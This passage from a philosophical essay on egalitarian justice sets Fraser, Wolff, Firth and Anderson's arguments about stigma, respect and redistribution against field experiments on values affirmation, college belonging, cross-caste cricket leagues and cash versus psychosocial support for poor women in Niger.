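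Fraser's main example is means-tested welfare, which goes only to people who can show that they are poor. No other kind of welfare moves money to the poor as directly, yet most egalitarians try to keep it to a minimum because it encourages the public to divide people into taxpayers who pay their way and claimants who do not. In the United States, Aid to Families with Dependent Children moved very little money, and its critics routinely described the mothers who received it as dependent and sexually irresponsible. "Welfare reform" came to mean ending the entitlement rather than ending poverty. Lawmakers then ended the entitlement, so the stigma eventually cost the mothers money as well. Fraser thinks it also harmed women who never claimed, because the fear of becoming a "welfare mother" kept many of them dependent on partners and bosses who could exploit them.

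Fraser concludes that redistributive reforms should be judged by more than their effects on shares. They should also maintain or raise the standing of the people they help. Reforms aimed at respect should likewise be judged by their economic effects, since they can cost people money. Special pregnancy leave, for example, recognises something distinctive about women, but it may also give employers a reason not to hire women of childbearing age. Fraser offers comparable worth as a model policy. It raises pay in jobs that employers undervalue because women do them, and it does so by changing how people value the work.

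*How culturally wise psychological interventions can help reduce poverty* (Thomas, Premand and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers offered the same small cash transfers to people in poor districts of Nairobi and varied only the message. People who heard that the cash was a way to support what they contributed to their community reported feeling less stigma than those who heard the usual language of aid. The finding supports Fraser, but it also gives resourcists some support, because it suggests that cash need not stigmatise if the giver describes it well. The experiment measured only what recipients felt, not what their neighbours thought of them.

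Officials can also undermine redistribution as they carry it out. In her doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Injustice*, Popescu (2018) recalls the block of flats in Bucharest where she grew up. Romania's communist government gave housing priority to unskilled workers with large families, such as her Roma neighbours. Her own parents, who had university degrees, came very low on the list, yet the Roma families got the worse flats. After communism fell, incomes in the two rows of blocks were much the same, but her parents found odd jobs faster because they were better educated and employers did not discriminate against them. One person's childhood cannot show how common this is, but it illustrates that officials who apply a rule in favour of a despised group may despise the group too.

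### Proving need

People who claim help because they are disadvantaged have to show that they are. Wolff (1998), in *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos*, argued that this can be humiliating. He imagined a person who is out of work when jobs are plentiful. If the state compensates people only for bad luck, he has to persuade the officials, and himself, that he did his best and nobody wanted him. Wolff called this *shameful revelation*. He thought a state that respects its citizens has reason to prefer unconditional benefits, even though these would also go to people who could work but would rather not.

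Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, replies that shame depends on people believing they lack a quality they need to have value as a person. In an ideal egalitarian society, citizens would not believe that anyone's worth depends on marketable talents, so admitting a lack of talent would be no more shameful than admitting to being short. If she is right, a perfectly egalitarian state could collect the information it needs without hurting anyone's self-respect.

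Firth defends only the ideal case. Stigma exists where people have not given up such beliefs, so her reply works only once the injustice is largely gone. She also sets aside two of Wolff's points about existing societies, that claimants may take constant demands for proof as a sign that nobody trusts them and that officials often treat claimants rudely. Wolff has since suggested gentler ways of assessing people, such as sensitive interviews combined with counselling.

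Anderson made a related argument by imagining a State Equality Board that posts a letter of explanation with each compensation cheque. The Board tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than those of normal people. It tells the untalented that their gifts are "too meager" to command much on the market. It tells people whom others find ugly and awkward that nobody will be obliged to befriend them, but that they can console themselves with what the money buys.

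Keeping the letters secret would not satisfy Anderson, who thinks that payments for inferior endowments rest on pity whatever is sent with them. Compassion is a response to suffering, whereas pitying sufferers involves comparing them with oneself and finding them inferior. Firth's account of what claimants would feel does not answer this, because Anderson objects to the reason for the payment. Firth also argues that a person's value is separate from the market value of her talents, so a state can compensate for low market value without insulting anyone. This is a good reply to the letter about talent, but not to the one about lives less worth living.

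The letter to the awkward is closest to Maya's case. In it, the state officially endorses private people's low opinion of someone. A supplement "because clients do not trust you" would do something similar. A tribunal that awarded Maya damages for discrimination would avoid this, since it would be compensating her for a wrong other people had done. But she would have to prove in public how often clients ignore her, and they might go on ignoring her afterwards. Anderson requires in general that the form of a remedy match the type of injustice. For the same reason, she doubts that a state could make up for someone's ugliness by preferring him to good-looking job applicants.

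### Teaching, mixing and the budget

In her later essay on capabilities, Anderson proposed two "nonresourcist remedies". Schools can change the curriculum and how they teach pupils to behave, to encourage cooperation across differences and undermine false stereotypes about women, disabled people, Muslims and other groups. Public institutions can design affirmative action to bring members of different groups into informal contact and cooperation, as well as to compensate people for what they were denied.

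Fraser is warier of affirmative action, which she lists with means-tested welfare among the measures that single out their beneficiaries. The two positions are compatible if the effects of affirmative action depend on its design. A firm that hires women as surveyors under a quota and sends them out alone gives clients a reason to wonder how they got the job. If it instead pairs them with men on long projects, the colleagues at least learn how good each other's work is.

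Nine argues that Anderson's remedies are resourcist after all. School curricula and hiring programmes are public policies, and resourcists recommend using public policy to create opportunities. Anderson says her remedies work indirectly, but Nine cannot see what separates direct from indirect uses of resources, or why a resourcist should not use both.

A remedy can involve resources because someone has to spend money on it, or because it works by giving the wronged people a larger share. Suppose the firm discussed earlier, whose managers listen to only 60 per cent of what the women say, has £6,000 to spend and employs ten women on £42,000 each. These figures are invented.

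| Use of the £6,000 | Each woman's pay | Women's allotted minutes | Portion managers listen to | Minutes heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps it | £42,000 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Bonus of £600 for each woman | £42,600 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Course that changes how managers listen | £42,000 | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The bonus and the course cost the same, but they change different variables in the formula b = f(x, z). The bonus raises x, the women's shares, and the course improves z, the hearing they get. A bonus has to cost money, whereas the women would gain just as much from a free conversation between the director and the managers if it changed the managers as much as the course does.

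Nine could answer that the course is a good, but the managers attend it, not the women. A revised curriculum goes to every child in the class, including those the stereotype will never harm. The women's shares therefore stay the same unless the list of resources also includes how others respond to them, and a longer list brings its own difficulties.

She is right that nothing prevents a resourcist government from paying for such a course. But the government has no reason to do so as long as its metric gives the firm the same score before and after. Pogge's version of resourcism can supply a reason, because he lets evidence about functioning correct the list of resources. Nine's objection is also stronger against affirmative action, since jobs are resources and hiring more women changes shares directly. Only the programme's effect on how colleagues and clients think belongs in z.

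The distinction between inputs and shares does not establish whether Anderson's remedies work. Experiments have tested several of them, or similar measures.

### Writing about one's values

One inexpensive remedy tried in schools is a short writing exercise. In *Reducing the Racial Achievement Gap*, Cohen, Garcia and colleagues (2006) studied seventh-graders (aged about 12) at a racially mixed middle school in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned some pupils to a *values affirmation*, in which they chose values that mattered to them and wrote a few lines about why. The others wrote about values that mattered less to them. The researchers expected that pupils who felt secure about who they were would be less disturbed by the threat of a stereotype. They ran the experiment twice, a year apart, with different pupils. Black pupils' grades rose, and the gap between them and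 white pupils narrowed by 40 per cent.

A follow-up, *Recursive processes in self-affirmation* (2009), covered three year groups of 133, 149 and 134 pupils. Over two years, the self-affirmation exercise raised Black pupils' average grade by 0.24 points, and low achievers gained most. Pupils who did the exercise had the same teachers, lessons and school budget as those who did not. If the result held widely, a school could narrow a gap that equal resources had left in place, without redistributing resources.

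The benefit of the self-affirmation exercise has not held widely. A later trial with about 2,500 pupils in six middle schools near Philadelphia found no clear benefit to minority pupils overall. In *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation Effects* (2017), Paul Hanselman and colleagues repeated the exercise in a setting where an earlier large trial had found lasting gains. They used the same procedures, found no effect, and could rule out a benefit larger than 0.10 standard deviations. None of the conditions psychologists had proposed for success explained the difference.

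These failures mean that critics of resource metrics cannot point to values affirmation as a remedy that works where larger shares fail. They don't show that money would have been enough, because none of the trials gave pupils more money. Values affirmation was also not quite the remedy Anderson had in mind, since it tries to strengthen the pupil without trying to change what teachers and classmates think of her.

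### Belonging at college

Gregory Walton, a psychologist at Stanford, and 36 collaborators tested a different message on a much larger scale in *Where and with whom does a brief social-belonging intervention promote progress* (2023). New students often worry that people like them do not belong at college. *Who gets to belong in college* describes the remedy of telling them that such worries are normal and ease with time. In the 2023 trial, 26,911 students at 22 American colleges spent less than half an hour on the online exercise before they arrived.

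More of the students who received the message completed their first year as full-time students, and the gains were larger in groups that had historically progressed at lower rates. The average effect was small but worthwhile for an exercise that takes half an hour online. The researchers estimated that using it at 749 four-year colleges would add about 12,000 such students a year, out of roughly a million.

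The message worked only at colleges where a student's group had opportunities to belong. Elsewhere, students who were told that things would improve did no better than those who weren't. Stanford News (2023) quotes Walton as saying that in such places "just working with students psychologically won't move the needle", and that colleges need to create better settings. Similarly, telling Maya that clients come round in the end would help her only if clients do come round.

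The trial compared a message with no message, so it does not show how well a bursary would have worked. It does show that a student's success can depend on something that neither she nor the college can buy for her individually. Some opportunities to belong do cost money, such as smaller classes or staff with time for students. Grades may also be a poor measure of the benefits of belonging. *Sense of belonging and academic outcomes among postsecondary students*, a meta-analysis from 2026, finds that belonging is more closely associated with motivation and engagement than with grades or staying enrolled. Most of that evidence is correlational, and confident students may feel they belong because they are doing well.

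### Playing on the same side

Neither of these exercises affects the people who hold the stereotype. Anderson's second remedy relies on contact between groups, which does. The economist Matt Lowe tested contact in *Types of Contact* (2021) by running cricket leagues for young men of different castes in northern India. He randomly assigned 1,261 men either to play or to stay out as a control group. He also randomized whether a player's teammates came from his own caste or from several, and which teams he faced.

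Men who had teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and showed less favouritism towards their own caste. They also did better when the experiment gave them a chance to trade with one another. Playing against men of other castes generally reduced dealings across caste lines. Across the leagues, the good effects outweighed the bad.

Every player got a place in a cricket league, but their teammates and opponents differed, so this is close to the philosophers' case of equal shares. It supports Anderson's emphasis on cooperation rather than mere mixing. If Maya and Tom compete for the same clients, working in one office might not help her, or might do harm. Cooperation may also not be enough if one person is badly outnumbered, as the lone women in the accounting teams were.

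Lowe did not test whether paying the men would have produced the same friendships. People can also be friends and trade with each other without having equal standing. A high-caste man may enjoy playing cricket with a low-caste teammate and still expect him to keep quiet at a village meeting.

### Cash and standing in Niger

A trial in Niger compared a cash grant with psychological and social support more directly. Bossuroy, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling psychosocial and capital constraints to alleviate poverty*, studied 4,712 very poor households in 322 villages. A woman in each household already received about $16 a month from the government. Public lotteries decided which of four packages each village got:

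- the monthly payments only (the control group)
- the payments, a core programme and a single grant of $127 ("Capital")
- the payments, the core programme and psychosocial support ("Psychosocial")
- the payments, the core programme, the grant and the support ("Full")

The core programme consisted of savings groups, coaching, a week of business training and advice on markets. For psychosocial support, the whole village, including elders and husbands, watched and discussed a short film about a couple who overcome hardship and build a livelihood with their neighbours' backing. The women also took a week-long course in skills such as setting goals, solving problems and speaking up. The film comes closer than anything else in these trials to Anderson's curriculum, because its audience included the people whose opinions could hold the women back.

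The table gives the results about 18 months after the programme, in standard deviations above the control group.

| | Capital | Psychosocial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Woman's mental health | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Closeness to the community | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Woman's control over her earnings | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Cost per woman | $482 | $263 | $584 |
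| Gain in consumption per dollar spent | $0.80 | $1.71 | $1.28 |

Adding psychosocial support to the grant cost $102 a woman and raised consumption by a further 0.13. Adding the grant to psychosocial support cost $321 a woman and raised consumption by 0.07, an increase that could be due to chance. The grant raised consumption faster, though. After six months, consumption had risen by 0.14 in the Capital villages and 0.08 in the Psychosocial villages, where the gain doubled over the following year.

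Women in all three programmes, including the one that gave the grant without the film or the course, also reported better standing in the community and more help from others. This counts against any claim that resources don't affect people's standing. But closeness to the community rose only half as much among women who got both the grant and the support as among those who got the support alone. Bossuroy and colleagues found hints that the grants led women to report more personal enemies and to feel more set apart from other villagers, though they found no sign of wider tension. Fraser's worry about marking recipients would lead us to expect something like this.

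Women's power within the household barely changed. They gained control of their own earnings, but none of the programmes gave them a clear say over household resources in general. Bossuroy and colleagues suggest that the women's share of household income, about 27 per cent in the control group, was still too small for a few extra percentage points to improve their bargaining position. A resourcist could take this as a reason to give them more money.

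The trial shows that, for women already receiving some cash, a film and a week's course added more per dollar than a further grant did. It does not show that psychosocial support works without money, since every woman in it received monthly cash. It also does not isolate the effect of the grant, because no village got the core programme alone. The savings groups, which brought women together every week, may have contributed to the results of all three programmes. The women were also desperately poor, so their shares of resources had not been equalised beforehand.

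Cash with little else attached can also improve mental health. *The power of the social*, a 2026 review, looked at 13 studies of country-wide financial schemes, most of them cash transfers, and counted ten as effective. A Tanzanian scheme reduced symptoms of depression among men but increased them among women. *Effects of Adolescent-Focused Integrated Social Protection on Depression* reports a possible explanation for the harm to women. Part of the money depended on conditions, such as taking children to health checks and making sure they attended school, and these tasks fell mostly on women who already had too much to do at home.

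In 2025, Thomas and colleagues reported a further experiment in 33 of the villages in Niger, with 2,628 women who had all received the psychosocial support. Some also attended a half-hour session that presented business success as a way to help one's family and community and keep the peace at home. Others attended a half-hour session about personal initiative and getting ahead, and the rest had no extra session.

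A year later, women who had attended the session about family and community were 0.12 standard deviations better off than women who had no session, on a combined measure of food security and business. In the control group, 46 per cent reported that their households had gone hungry or without food for a whole day during the past year, and the figure was 5.7 percentage points lower among women who had attended this session. The session about personal initiative produced a gain of 0.07, which could be chance. The difference between the two sessions could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that either message is better.

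Thomas and colleagues had reason to think that respect affects income. In the earlier trial, women who felt that their community listened to them and respected them tended to earn more from their businesses, although higher earnings may also lead a community to listen to a woman. The half-hour sessions did not show which causes the other, because only the women attended them and neither session measurably changed the women's standing in the village.
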